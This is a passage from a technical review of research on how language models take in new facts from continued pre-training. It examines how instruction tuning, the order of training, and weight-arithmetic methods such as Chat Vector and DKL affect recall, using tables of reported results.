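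Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, came close to running this experiment on real documents. They continued pre-training six open models with 1 to 8 billion weights, from the OLMo2, Llama and Gemma families. The new text was about 6 billion tokens of educational web pages, all crawled after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its original training data ends. The test questions came from Daily Oracle, which generates true/false and four-option questions from daily news. For most of the models, nearly 4,900 questions of each type were about events after the cutoff.

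Some base models improved without instruction tuning. The main measure was Macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights each possible answer equally, so a model gains little by always answering "yes". On questions about events after the cutoff, OLMo2-7B gained 0.09 and Gemma-3-1B gained 0.07. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 0.02, and the smallest Llama model lost 0.01. Retraining two of the models shifted the results by up to 0.015, so the smallest changes may be noise. The larger gains are evidence that a base model can use some of what it learns from new documents without instruction tuning.

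The model may not be gaining facts, however. Only about 1% of the questions came from articles in the training text. Öncel and colleagues wrote more questions from articles that were in it, and the models improved about as much on those. They also wrote questions from pages published after the training text ended, about events the models could not have read about. Five of the six models still improved, and the average gain across all six was 0.028, compared with 0.043 on the ordinary questions about events after the cutoff. The researchers take this as a sign of more up-to-date knowledge and reasoning, and as evidence against memorisation. It also means that much of the improvement did not depend on having read the answer. A model that has read about 2025 may be better at judging what is likely to have happened that year.

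The averages also hide many changes in individual answers. After continued pre-training, Llama-3.1-8B's answers changed from wrong to right on 16.0% of the true/false questions about recent events and from right to wrong on 14.2%. Because each question has only two possible answers, many of these changes could be due to guessing.

The researchers then fine-tuned OLMo2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with and without training on the new documents. All the models went through the same supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on Tülu 3, an open collection of instructions. Some then went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely. The table gives percentage accuracy on questions about events after the cutoff, and the interaction effects calculated from it in percentage points. The last column uses SFT followed by DPO in place of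 SFT alone.

| Model and question type | Neither | Documents only | SFT only | Both | Interaction, SFT | Interaction, SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B, multiple choice | 50 | 53 | 44 | 46 | −1 | −2 |
| OLMo2-7B, true/false | 54 | 63 | 52 | 57 | −4 | −2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 49 | 51 | 38 | 47 | +7 | +5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, true/false | 64 | 66 | 53 | 55 | 0 | −4 |

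Rounding alone can shift each interaction effect by up to 2 points, so only the Llama result on multiple-choice questions is clearly positive. That result depends on the training settings. The Llama rows come from the higher of two learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights. At a rate ten times lower, the effect after SFT was 4 points, and with a larger and less selective set of web pages it was 1 point.

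Even the 7-point effect fits the two-stage picture poorly. The Llama model scored 47% with both phases, below the 51% it scored with the documents alone. The effect is positive because tuning lowered the score by 11 points without the documents and by only 4 with them. Training on the documents seems to have reduced the damage from tuning, which is quite different from tuning making the documents' contents accessible.

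SFT lowered accuracy in all four rows, with or without the documents, and the scoring may be partly responsible. The researchers scored the instruct models on generated answers, but apparently not the base models. On the true/false questions, OLMo2-7B with SFT only had an accuracy of 52% and a Macro-F1 of 0.37. Because "yes" and "no" were almost equally common, a model that always gave the same answer would get about 50% and 0.33. This model must have given the same answer nearly every time, so its score is a poor guide to what it knew. If tuned models often answer this way, the documents have less room to raise their scores, and the comparison could miss a real positive interaction.

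The figures for OLMo2-7B are also not entirely consistent. The documents raised its true/false accuracy before tuning by 12.2 points if calculated from the count of changed answers, but by 9 points if calculated from the accuracy scores. Using the larger figure would make the interaction more negative.

Öncel and colleagues conclude that the gains from new documents survive SFT, and the table supports this. In every row, the SFT model that had been trained on the documents scored 2 to 9 points higher than the one that hadn't. Adding DPO after SFT slightly helped OLMo2-7B and slightly hurt Llama-3.1-8B on the researchers' main measure. But saying that gains survive SFT is a much weaker claim than the two-stage picture, in which they appear only after tuning.

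The question format also matters. A true/false or multiple-choice question puts the right answer, or a statement that contains it, in the prompt, so the model only has to recognise it. Allen-Zhu and Li's models failed when they had to produce an employer's name from a person's name. A model could well pick Jennifer Lame from a list of four film editors and still be unable to name her unprompted. The lack of a consistent interaction in this experiment is therefore good evidence about recognising answers but weak evidence about recalling them.

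### A security model before and after tuning

Two Cisco models allow a rougher version of the same comparison. Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*, 2025) continued pre-training Llama-3.1-8B on about 5 billion tokens of cybersecurity text. Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, 2025) then turned the result into a chat model with SFT and preference training. They deliberately avoided teaching new security knowledge at that stage and relied on the earlier training to supply it.

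When the base and chat models received the same prompts with five solved examples, they scored almost the same on three multiple-choice tests. Weerawardhena and colleagues present this as evidence that the chat model retained what the base model knew. The result also suggests that the base model could already use this knowledge and needed only a few examples of how to answer. In that sense, tuning made the knowledge more convenient to use, because users no longer have to supply the examples.

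Only one of the three tests is informative. On CyberMetric and SecBench, the security text had not improved the base model, so equal scores there can't be used to judge access to newly learned facts. The third test, CTIBench-MCQA, is a set of multiple-choice questions about security threats, and the security text had raised the base model's score on it by 3.9 points. The text had helped the base model most on CTIBench-RCM, in which a model reads a description of a software flaw and names the type of weakness behind it, using a standard catalogue. Weerawardhena and colleagues left this task out of the comparison because instruct models tend to answer few-shot prompts at too much length.

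Together, the two reports also give percentage scores for all four combinations. The model with tuning only is Meta's own chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. The last column is again calculated from the others.

| Test | Neither | Documents only | Tuning only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTIBench-MCQA | 62.3 | 66.2 | 61.7 | 64.4 | −1.2 |
| CTIBench-RCM | 63.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 | 69.2 | +4.4 |
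| CyberMetric | 84.8 | 84.8 | 84.7 | 83.0 | −1.7 |
| SecBench | 73.5 | 72.3 | 72.3 | 68.5 | −2.6 |

This comparison is uncontrolled because Meta and Cisco tuned their models on different data, and the base models were given five examples while the chat models were given none. Still, the pattern resembles the one in the news experiment. Three of the four effects are slightly negative. The fourth is positive because Meta's chat model did much worse than its base model. Even in that case, the security model trained in both phases scored below the one trained only on documents.

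### Gains that appear only after fine-tuning

The best evidence for hidden gains of this kind comes from ordinary pre-training rather than from training on new documents. In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, that its makers had saved at intervals during pre-training. They compared each fine-tuned copy with the same copy before fine-tuning. This comparison tests how much more pre-training helps when fine-tuning follows, using later copies in place of models trained on new documents.

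On some tasks, such as HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a short text), the untuned model improved early in pre-training and then levelled off, and fine-tuning added nothing. On others, the untuned model never improved. These included MNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another), XSum (summarizing a news article in one sentence) and BoolQ (answering yes/no questions about a passage). Yet when the researchers fine-tuned the saved copies of the model on tasks from this second group, copies from later in pre-training generally did better than earlier ones, up to around step 424,000. Sun and Dredze infer that the model had been improving all along, but that the improvement could not show without fine-tuning.

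That is a positive interaction, and it holds across many copies of the model. But none of these three tasks tests stored facts, because the prompt contains the sentences, article or passage that the model needs. The untuned model also scored at about chance on the classification tasks, the floor effect described above. Its flat scores could mean that it was learning nothing, or that it was learning a great deal but could not yet give the right kind of answer.

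A later copy might also simply learn faster. The researchers gave each copy up to 6,000 examples of a task and a fixed number of passes over them, so if more pre-training makes a model learn faster, the later copies will score higher even if no copy had any hidden ability beforehand. The experiment cannot distinguish faster learning from hidden ability. Another result suggests that format played a part. Early copies did well after fine-tuning only if the test prompts looked like the fine-tuning examples, while later copies also did well with instructions in ordinary language. The model had evidently learned something about following instructions from the extra pre-training, which would raise scores after fine-tuning without any additional knowledge.

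Fine-tuning also damaged abilities it did not train. Models fine-tuned on a classification task scored on average 61.4% lower, in relative terms, on writing tasks. Fine-tuning on writing tasks did almost no harm to classification. Testing tuned models in a different format from their tuning task could therefore make them look as if they had lost knowledge.

All of Sun and Dredze's results on saved copies come from one small model. They also tuned Llama-3 8B, but only in its final state, where fine-tuning helped little or not at all on most tasks. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) tuned saved copies of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion weights on tasks including MMLU and school maths, to forecast when a model's few-shot scores would begin to rise above chance. Sun and Dredze report that scores after fine-tuning can be used to predict this rise. If so, more pre-training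 would eventually bring out at least some of these hidden gains without fine-tuning.

### Falling loss and unstable recall

The argument so far depends on the assumption that continued pre-training puts the facts into the weights, and that a falling loss is a sign of this. Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) tested this in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* by questioning models throughout training. They chose 100 well-documented people and places, half of them mentioned very often in a large pre-training dataset and half less often. They then trained three models for ten epochs, or passes over the text, on recent versions of 9,171 Wikipedia articles about them. The models were OLMo 7B and two Llama models with 1 and 8 billion weights. After every epoch, each model answered ten questions about each person or place. The score was the share of the words in the reference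 answer that also appeared in the model's answer.

Perplexity fell steadily in every model, but recall did not consistently improve. With standard low-rank training, OLMo's perplexity fell from 8.28 after the second epoch to 7.65 after the tenth, while its recall dropped from 45% to 35%, below the 41% it had started with. A developer who kept the checkpoint with the lowest perplexity would have kept one of the worst for factual questions. OLMo's best recall was 49%, after the second epoch of training with a penalty that discouraged the model from changing too much between epochs. By the tenth epoch, this model's recall had fallen to 42%.

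The other two models fit the description less well. The 8-billion-weight Llama started at 52% and mostly stayed within a few points of that. The 1-billion-weight model rose from 30% to 40% by the fourth epoch and had the same score at the sixth, eighth and tenth. But its recall collapsed when Mousavi and colleagues trained it for 100 epochs on only the 100 main articles, peaking at 37–38% between the third and fifth epochs and later settling at 20–23%.

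Average loss can fall even as a model gets worse at recalling the tested facts, because the loss is averaged over every token in a document and few tokens state a tested fact. If one token in fifty does, the loss on that token can rise by a full unit and the average will still fall, provided the other 49 each improve by slightly more than 0.02. A model can achieve that by getting better at predicting Wikipedia's phrasing, or names that an article repeats. These models also had a perplexity between 7 and 8, far from the 1 that would indicate perfect prediction, so unlike Jiang and colleagues' film model, they had not memorised their articles. Some of their wrong answers may therefore concern facts that they never stored.

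Whether a model learned updated facts about a person or place depended partly on how often the original training data mentioned them, though perhaps less than Mousavi and colleagues suggest when they call this the strongest predictor. Their evidence is a count of how many people and places passed 60% recall. OLMo began at 49% for the frequently mentioned group, which includes Barack Obama and France, and at 33% for the less frequently mentioned group, which includes Tom Waits and Mangalore, so the same improvement would take fewer of the second group past 60%. In OLMo's best epoch, average recall rose by 7 points for the frequent group and 9 for the less frequent one. Standard training did favour the frequent group, with gains of 6 and 2 points after two epochs. Every name had to appear in at least 1,000 documents, so neither group included anyone truly obscure.

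Mousavi and colleagues also tried retrieval, which means finding relevant documents and putting them in the prompt instead of training the model on them. The table compares each model's average recall (in per cent) at its best point in training with its recall when the prompt contained the right article.

| Model | Frequent, after training | Frequent, article in prompt | Less frequent, after training | Less frequent, article in prompt |
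|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 56 | 64 | 42 | 61 |
| Llama 8B | 63 | 67 | 47 | 70 |
| Llama 1B | 50 | 62 | 33 | 58 |

When retrieval put the article in the prompt, the models did about as well on the less frequent group as on the frequent one. So the questions about less familiar names were not much harder, and the articles did contain the answers. The models had trouble learning that information from training, and more trouble where they had known less beforehand. But this result cannot show whether they failed to store the facts or stored them and could not recall them, because having the answer in the prompt helps in both cases.

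The scores may also have fallen because ten epochs of training on plain documents eroded the models' ability to answer questions, as happened to Jiang and colleagues' models. All three were instruct models when the experiment began. The smaller Llama's accuracy on MMLU fell from 40% to 24%, about the level of guessing. But its factual recall held steady at 40% over the later epochs, so losing the multiple-choice format evidently did not stop it from answering open questions. OLMo's MMLU accuracy fell only from 50% to 43% while its recall dropped below its starting point, so losing the ability to answer questions is unlikely to explain the whole decline.

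Mousavi and colleagues did not tune the models again after training them on the documents, so their experiment does not directly test the two-stage explanation. A direct test would briefly tune the models from both the second and tenth epochs on questions about other people and places. If the tenth-epoch model then answered as accurately as the second-epoch model, it had kept the facts but had become less likely to produce them when asked; if it still did worse, the extra training had probably overwritten them.

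## Whether instruction tuning has to come after the documents

Developers who add documents to a model usually train it on the documents first and on questions afterwards. Jiang and colleagues tried other orders with their articles on films from 2023, and the models trained on questions before the new articles did much better. This result is surprising under the two-stage picture, because tuning can hardly give access to a fact that the model has not yet stored.

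### The same films in different orders

The experiment divides the films into 1,720 practice films and 256 test films. Training used articles about both groups but questions about only the practice films. Questions about the test films appeared only in the final test. A language model wrote about five questions per article, each naming its film. To save time, the experiment used only the opening section of each article.

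Training normally made ten passes over the articles for Llama-2 7B and five for Llama-2 70B. When the questions came last, training made a single pass over them, because more passes usually lowered accuracy. The table gives the percentage of questions about the test films that each model answered with an exact match.

| Training, in order | 7B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 17.2 |
| Test articles | 27.6 | 41.7 |
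| Practice articles, then test articles | 26.9 | – |
| Test articles, then practice questions | 27.1 | – |
| Practice and test articles, then practice questions (the standard order) | 30.3 | 46.4 |
| Practice and test articles, then practice questions mixed with test articles | 30.2 | – |
| Everything mixed | 39.4 | 57.1 |
| Practice questions, then test articles | 28.6 | 49.7 |
| Practice questions, then practice articles, then test articles | 32.5 | 54.6 |
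| Practice questions and articles mixed, then test articles | 45.4 | 62.7 |
| Practice questions, then practice questions and articles mixed, then test articles | 48.1 | – |
| None, but with the article in the prompt | 72.2 | 78.2 |

The test has about five questions per film, or roughly 1,260 in total. Chance alone can easily move a score by 2 points on a test that size, so differences of less than about 3 points deserve little weight.

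### What questions add afterwards

The 7B model trained only on the test articles scored 27.6%. Tuning it afterwards on roughly 8,500 practice questions did not help (27.1%), and neither did adding the articles those questions were about without the questions themselves (26.9%). The standard order, in which the model trained on both sets of articles and then on the questions, scored slightly higher, at 30.3%. If that small gain is real, it comes from answering questions about articles the model has already trained on.

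Forgetting does not explain the low score. To check whether tuning erased some facts while making others accessible, Jiang and colleagues mixed the test articles in with the practice questions during tuning, so that the model kept training on them. Accuracy was 30.2%, practically the same as without the articles.

These results are weaker evidence against the two-stage picture than they seem, because the document training included 64 question-answer pairs that may already have taught the model some of the retrieval skill that tuning is supposed to provide. Adding thousands of questions to those 64 made almost no difference, but the experiment did not measure the effect of the 64 themselves. A defender of the two-stage picture could reply that this small amount of tuning had already made the facts accessible, much as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts.

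The rest of the table weakens that reply. With other training orders, the 7B model reached 48.1% on the same test articles, so 64 pairs clearly had not made accessible everything the model could have learned to answer. The interaction effect also cannot be calculated from these scores, because no model trained on the practice questions without the test articles. The untrained model's 9.5% is a poor substitute, since practice on film questions alone might improve its guesses.

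Jiang and colleagues call the gap between perfect prediction and poor answers the "perplexity curse". Despite the name, accuracy rose as perplexity fell towards 1. After that, more passes over the articles or a higher learning rate generally raised accuracy further, until the rate became too high. Two models can therefore predict the same articles perfectly and differ in how many questions they can answer. The extra training also made the models worse at answering questions from Natural Questions, an older collection based largely on Wikipedia.

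### Questions before their documents

Jiang and colleagues call their alternative pre-instruction-tuning. In its main form, the model trains on practice questions and practice articles together, then on the test articles. Although training ends with plain text, the 7B model scored 45.4%, compared with 30.3% in the standard order, and the 70B model scored 62.7%, compared with 46.4%. Both orders use the same articles and questions, so better guessing from the practice questions is unlikely to explain a gap of 15 or 16 points.

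In the standard order, the model saw each practice question once, while the questions-first model saw it three times. Questions-first training reached only 33.3% with a single pass and 46.5% with ten, so most of its advantage depends on repetition. But repeating the questions usually hurt the model trained in the standard order, so the extra passes seem to help only when new documents follow.

The effect of the practice phase depended on the model's size and on how the practice questions and articles were combined. Training on the practice questions without their articles raised the 7B model's score by one point over training on the test articles alone. The same treatment raised the 70B model's score by 8 points, to above its score in the standard order, so a large model may need less help connecting questions with documents. When the practice articles followed the practice questions in a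 separate phase, the 7B model reached 32.5% on the test films, but its accuracy on the practice questions fell from almost perfect to 30% by the end of that phase. Keeping the questions in the training data alongside the articles prevented this drop, and accuracy on the test films rose to 45.4%.

When questions and articles are mixed, it is unclear which the model learns first, so the researchers also fixed the order within the mixture. The model scored 38.2% when each practice film's questions appeared three times in a row, followed by three copies of its article. When the three copies of the article came first, it scored 27.2%, no better than with no practice films. This is the cleanest comparison in the paper because both arrangements use the same material and the same number of repetitions.

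In another arrangement, the model trained on all the practice material three times, with each film's questions always just before its article or always just after it. The scores were close, at 45.9% with the questions first and 43.2% with the article first. A smaller gap is to be expected here, because from the second pass onwards the model had already trained on each film's questions before it returned to the article, in either order.

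Jiang and colleagues conclude that a model should learn how people will ask for knowledge before it learns to absorb knowledge from complicated documents. A further comparison fits this less decisively, with a score of 48.1% when an extra round of practice questions came at the start and 44.4% when the same round came between the mixture and the test articles.

Another possible explanation is that practice questions merely show the model which words in an article matter. To test this, the researchers trained on the test articles again, giving words that occur in the answers twice the weight of all others. The model's output contained the right answer for 32.7% of the questions, compared with 31.6% without the weighting, so emphasizing the answer words barely helped. However, the test is fairly weak, because once a model predicts every token with near certainty, there is hardly any loss left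 to reweight.

Mixing everything together helped Allen-Zhu and Li's small model far more than it helped Llama-2 7B, which gained 9 points over the standard order. Jiang and colleagues suspect that Llama-2 had already learned some retrieval from the questions and answers in its pre-training text, which would explain why the standard order did not fail completely. Changing the order helps a good deal, but it does not make all of the articles' contents available to the model. Even with Jiang and colleagues' best order, the 7B model scored 24 points lower than it did with the article in the prompt.

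### Other topics and other models

Film articles and the questions about them resemble one another, so a model trained on practice articles and questions about 1,720 films may have learned only that films have editors, directors and release dates. Jiang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with practice articles and questions from other parts of Wikipedia, and again tested the models on films.

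| Practice material | Order | 7B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Standard | 30.3 | 46.4 |
| Films | Questions first | 45.4 | 62.7 |
| Other topics | Standard | 23.6 | 42.8 |
| Other topics | Questions first | 36.9 | 55.2 |

Both training orders were somewhat less accurate when the practice topics were unfamiliar, but training on questions first still scored 12 to 13 points higher. The model therefore learns something from practice that isn't specific to films.

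The skill also carried over to another kind of document. Llama-2 7B practiced on the other topics, then trained on invented biographies from Allen-Zhu and Li's work, and answered 58.1% of the questions about them. A model that trained only on the biographies answered 29.6%. With the biography in the prompt, the score was 95.2%, so a large gap remained here too. The researchers also collected 93 questions that real people had asked Google about the test films. Questions-first training raised accuracy on these from 21.5% to 29.0%, a difference of only seven questions.

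In *Self-Tuning*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024) independently ran the same comparison on newer articles. They used the first paragraphs of Wikipedia pages that appeared in September and October 2023, and made sure the practice and test documents shared no facts. For Llama-2 7B, they also used a set of news stories. The table gives each model's exact-match accuracy and its perplexity on the test documents.

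| Model and test documents | Accuracy, standard order | Accuracy, questions first | Perplexity, standard order | Perplexity, questions first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, biographies | 5.1 | 11.6 | 6.83 | 2.08 |
| Llama-2 7B, many topics | 5.7 | 8.7 | 2.73 | 1.96 |
| Llama-2 7B, news | 13.4 | 19.0 | 3.27 | 1.67 |
| Llama-2 7B, films after practice on biographies | 3.8 | 4.5 | 2.83 | 1.52 |
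| Mistral 7B, biographies | 13.9 | 23.1 | 2.84 | 1.42 |
| Qwen2 7B, biographies | 9.4 | 9.5 | 2.77 | 1.97 |

Questions-first training did clearly better in four of the six comparisons. Qwen2 did not improve, possibly because its pre-training had already included so many questions that the practice added little, but the experiment does not test this. The benefit also nearly disappeared when the practice material was biographies and the later documents were about films, whereas Jiang and colleagues had found a large gain across topics. Their practice material covered many subjects, and this variety may explain why the skill transferred.

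The perplexities make the gains harder to interpret. All the models were trained on the test documents for the same number of passes, but those trained in the standard order remained much worse at predicting them. On the biographies, Llama-2 started at a perplexity of 8.41 and was still at 6.83 after the standard training. It had hardly memorised the documents, so a wrong answer could mean that it had never stored the fact. Questions-first training may therefore owe some of its advantage to better storage. Jiang and colleagues' models provide better evidence about access to stored facts, because their perplexity on the articles had reached 1 while accuracy was still low.

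Training on questions first and ending on plain documents improved answers to the kind of question the model had practised, but left it less able to cope with an unfamiliar format. Zhang and colleagues also showed the models a statement and asked them to reply that it was true, false or impossible to judge. On the biographies, the questions-first model got 11.9% right, and the model trained in the standard order got 39.1%. For films the scores were 3.0% and 51.7%. Always answering "yes" would have scored well over 60% on both sets, so these models must often have failed to give a usable reply. Tuning at the end is therefore still useful, even if it is not needed to make the facts accessible.

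Self-Tuning, the researchers' own method, extends the practice phase. Besides answering ordinary questions, the model does exercises that a program makes from the practice documents: writing a title, filling in a missing name, completing a sentence or reproducing a text from its topic. The test documents remain plain text. When Llama-2 did these exercises and then read the test documents without further practice, it answered 23.7% of the questions about the biographies, twice as many as after practice on questions alone. Reviewing practice questions while reading the test documents raised this to 31.5%, almost the same as the 31.8% the original model scored with the document in its prompt.

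The full method ends with another phase of training on plain documents and reached a perplexity of 1.11, so better memorisation again explains part of its result. The result is still a strong counterexample to the idea that tuning must come last. It also suggests that the type of practice matters at least as much as the order, since the exercises helped more than moving the questions had.

Researchers can also change the training method without changing when the model sees the questions. *Enhancing LLM Knowledge Learning through Generalization* (2025) reuses the film articles with Llama-2 7B and the smaller Qwen2 1.5B, and tests the models both before and after instruction tuning. With the same number of training steps as competing methods, its method improves answers even before instruction tuning, so the tuning cannot have caused that improvement.

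### Adding instruction tuning by arithmetic

Many companies publish a base model together with its instruct version. Subtracting the base model's weights from the instruct model's leaves the total change that instruction tuning and the later stages made. Anyone can then train the base model on new documents and add this change to the result, without any tuning data. If $\theta_{\text{base}}$ stands for the weights of the base model, $\theta_{\text{docs}}$ for its weights after the new documents and $\theta_{\text{instruct}}$ for those of the published instruct model, the combined model is

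$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{docs}} - \theta_{\text{base}}) + \beta\,(\theta_{\text{instruct}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

The factors $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of each change. When both are 1, the formula adds the change from instruction tuning to the model trained on the documents.

This is a useful test of the two-stage picture because the instruction change predates the new documents, so it cannot contain their facts and was not fitted to how the new model stores them. If the combined model can answer questions about the documents, a general skill in answering questions is enough to reach those facts. The order of the two changes also doesn't matter, because adding them in either order gives the same sum.

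The method works well for restoring the ability to follow instructions, which is what most researchers have used it for. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, trained Llama-2 13B on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese and then added the difference in weights between Meta's chat model and its base. GPT-4 gave the resulting model's replies in Chinese an average of 7.03 out of 10, compared with 6.13 when the Chinese model was instead fine-tuned on about 80,000 prompts and responses. Some combined models often replied in English. The only test of knowledge was a set of general exam questions, on which a smaller model scored 26.9% with the chat difference and 25.9% without it. Both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and none of the questions were about particular facts in the new text.

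Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues (2024) came closer to the problem of new facts in *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning* by training Llama-3 8B on news published between December 2023 and September 2024. After a billion tokens of news, the share of prompts on a standard test for which the instruct model followed every instruction fell from 35.3% to 22.6%. When they instead trained the base model on the same news and then added the difference in weights between the original instruct and base models, the share was 37.5%. But the researchers used general tests such as MMLU and GSM8K and never asked the models about the news, so their results show that this method preserves instruction-following, but not whether users can retrieve the new facts.

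In *RE-Adapt*, Fleshman and Van Durme (2024) trained three base models on news articles from 2020, then added the weight changes from instruction tuning. They applied the changes from both kinds of training at half strength. They tested the models on 21,681 questions about the articles, without giving them the articles. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer anywhere, so that long replies were not at a disadvantage. The table gives percentage accuracy, with the combined model in the last column.

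| Model | Base | Base with news | Instruct | Instruct with news | Base with news plus instruction change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0 | 3 | 19 | 22 | 27 |
| Gemma 7B | 2 | 4 | 9 | 18 | 18 |
| Mistral 7B | 5 | 8 | 16 | 21 | 22 |

Training on the news raised the base models' scores by 2 or 3 points. The combined models scored 6 to 9 points above the original instruct models, so the interaction effect is positive for all three, at 3 to 7 points, as the two-stage picture predicts. But the base models' scores are a poor measure of what they knew. Llama-3 8B scored only 3% on Natural Questions before any new training, while its instruct version scored 34%. A gap that large on old, well-known facts must come mostly from the base model's failure to give an answer, and that failure can produce a positive interaction without any change in access to the facts.

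Part of the improvement from 19% to 27% on the news questions may have come from halving the instruction change. Fleshman and Van Durme found that reducing this change improved Llama-3's answers to Natural Questions even without new documents. They suspect that full instruction tuning had degraded some of the knowledge from pre-training. Testing a model with half the instruction change and no news would have shown how much the halving contributed. The news was also old enough for the models to have read about the same events in pre-training.

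A second test in the same paper uses harder questions, chosen because GPT-4 could not answer them without looking anything up. The combined models answered 4% to 6% of these correctly after training on the relevant passages, compared with 1% to 3% for the untouched instruct models. With the right passage in the prompt, the instruct models answered 24% to 32% correctly. So on facts that were more likely to be new, either already knowing how to answer questions helped the models retrieve very little of what they had stored, or they had stored very little.

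The instruct models that were then trained directly on the 2020 news had their tuning first and the documents last, and they still improved by 3 to 9 points on the news questions. But Llama-3's accuracy on another test, Natural Questions, dropped from 34% to 22%. How much damage this order does depends on the training method. In *IKnow*, Zhang, Mai and Flek (2025) gave a small Llama instruct model plain next-word training on news-style articles. When the training could change every weight, the overlap between the model's answers and the reference answers fell from 34.7 to 0.2 on a scale of 100. With low-rank training, it rose to 37.2.

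### New manuals and old skills

*DKL* (2026), the most recent test of weight arithmetic, uses documents that a company might want a model to learn. Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues trained models on two IBM technical manuals and ten long general articles from the QuALITY collection. Their method adds the weight change from training on the documents to the instruct model, and uses separate questions to tune the strength of that change.

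DKL also repairs a mismatch between the two models. Instruct models use special markers to separate the user's text from the model's, and the base model has never learned what these markers mean. DKL therefore gives the base model the instruct model's token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token, before training it on the documents. For Mistral 7B on the first manual, this made only a 1-point difference. For Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, accuracy was 25.4% with the repair and 11.8% without it, compared with 18.4% for the instruct model with no training on the manual.

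The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly with no document in the prompt. Another language model judged the answers, and it agreed with human judges in 84% of the cases they checked. The Chat Vector column gives results for the simpler sum that Huang and colleagues proposed.

| Documents | Model | Untouched instruct model | Chat Vector | DKL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
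| First manual | Mistral 7B | 53.7 | 71.5 | 73.8 |
| First manual | Llama-3.1 8B | 52.4 | 71.1 | 72.2 |
| Second manual | Mistral 7B | 27.5 | 29.8 | 41.0 |
| Second manual | Llama-3.1 8B | 26.6 | 33.5 | 34.9 |
| QuALITY articles | Mistral 7B | 17.6 | 11.7 | 25.8 |
| QuALITY articles | Llama-3.1 8B | 4.1 | 12.7 | 12.7 |

The arithmetic appears to succeed in almost every case, except that the Chat Vector version of Mistral did worse on the QuALITY articles than a model that had not been trained on them. But DKL's training text also contained generated questions and answers about the same documents, which had half as many words as the documents did. The Chat Vector models took equally long to train, which suggests that their training included these questions too. The scores thus mix facts that the models had to extract from a document with facts that their training had already presented as answers.

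Bhushan and colleagues also trained a version on the first manual without any questions. It answered 52.8% of the test questions about chapters 1 to 3 and 66.0% of those about chapters 4 and 5. Its overall score was about 61%, since these percentages fit 125 and 188 questions, which add up to the full test of 313. The untouched instruct models scored between 52% and 54%. A gain of 7 or 8 points with neither questions about the manual nor later tuning is encouraging, but it is modest for a test this small, where each score has a standard error of almost 3 points.

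The researchers then added generated questions, but only about chapters 1 to 3. Accuracy rose by 26.4 points on those chapters and by 2.7 points on chapters 4 and 5, or five more correct answers out of 188. Bhushan and colleagues read the smaller gain as a sign that questions about part of a document help with the rest, as they did for Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people. Five answers are too few to support that. The instruction change had already given the model a general skill in answering questions, so it had less to learn from practice on three chapters than a small model trained from scratch had learned from questions. Nearly all of the measurable benefit was on the chapters that the questions covered, where the model could learn the facts from the questions themselves.

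## Which tuning questions unlock the remaining facts

Allen-Zhu and Li found that tuning on questions about some people unlocked facts about others when the biographies varied enough, while Bhushan and colleagues found that tuning on questions about part of a manual hardly helped with the rest. What a tuning set can unlock therefore depends on more than which facts it mentions. It also seems to depend on how the documents phrased those facts, based on one theoretical result, and on how well the model already knows the answers, based on several experiments.

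### Covering the phrasings in the documents

*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (Xu and Chen, 2025) analyses a very small transformer trained first on sentences and then on questions. Each sentence links a subject to an answer through one of several relation templates, which are phrases with the same meaning, such as "was born in", "hails from" or "is a native of". Three numbers matter: the total number of templates, $|R|$; the number of templates the documents use for each frequently mentioned fact, $K$; and the number of such facts in the tuning set, $n$.

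During pre-training, the model learns to follow a name with a template, such as "was born in", and to follow the name and template with the answer, such as a city. A question contains only the name and a token that marks the question format, so before tuning the model tends to continue it with a template instead of the answer. In Xu and Chen's equations, the first tuning step mainly weakens this tendency. When the format token is present, the templates in which the tuning facts appeared during pre-training get lower scores, which makes the model more likely to give the answer.

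Tuning also helps with facts that no tuning question mentions, because many facts share each template. But if none of the tuning facts used a template, its score stays high. The model may then be unable to recall a fact it learned through that template when asked a question, even though it can still complete the original sentence.

If the tuning set is large enough, the share of held-out questions that the model gets wrong is, with high probability, at most

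$$|R| \exp\left(-\frac{nK^2}{2|R|^2}\right)$$

If $nK$ is too small compared with $|R|$, the error rate can instead stay above a fixed level. The formula does not include the number of stored facts, so the same tuning set could unlock a thousand facts or a million, as long as the network is big enough to store them.

Suppose there are 10 templates and 20 tuning facts. If each fact appeared in one template, the chance that all 20 miss a particular template would be $0.9^{20}$, or 12%. If each appeared in two, it would be $0.8^{20}$, or about 1%. The theorem requires the tuning facts to cover each template often enough, not just once. With two templates per fact ($K = 2$), 20 tuning facts give a limit above 100%, which is useless, while 400 give 0.3%. With $K = 1$, reaching 0.3% takes 1,600 facts, so doubling the number of templates per fact lowers the limit as much as quadrupling the number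 of tuning facts. The theorem also has conditions with unspecified constants, so these figures illustrate only how the limit changes.

Xu and Chen trained GPT-2 from scratch on reworded sentences about films and their directors, then tuned it on questions. Accuracy on films outside the tuning set rose with both the number of phrasings and the number of questions, as the theorem implies.

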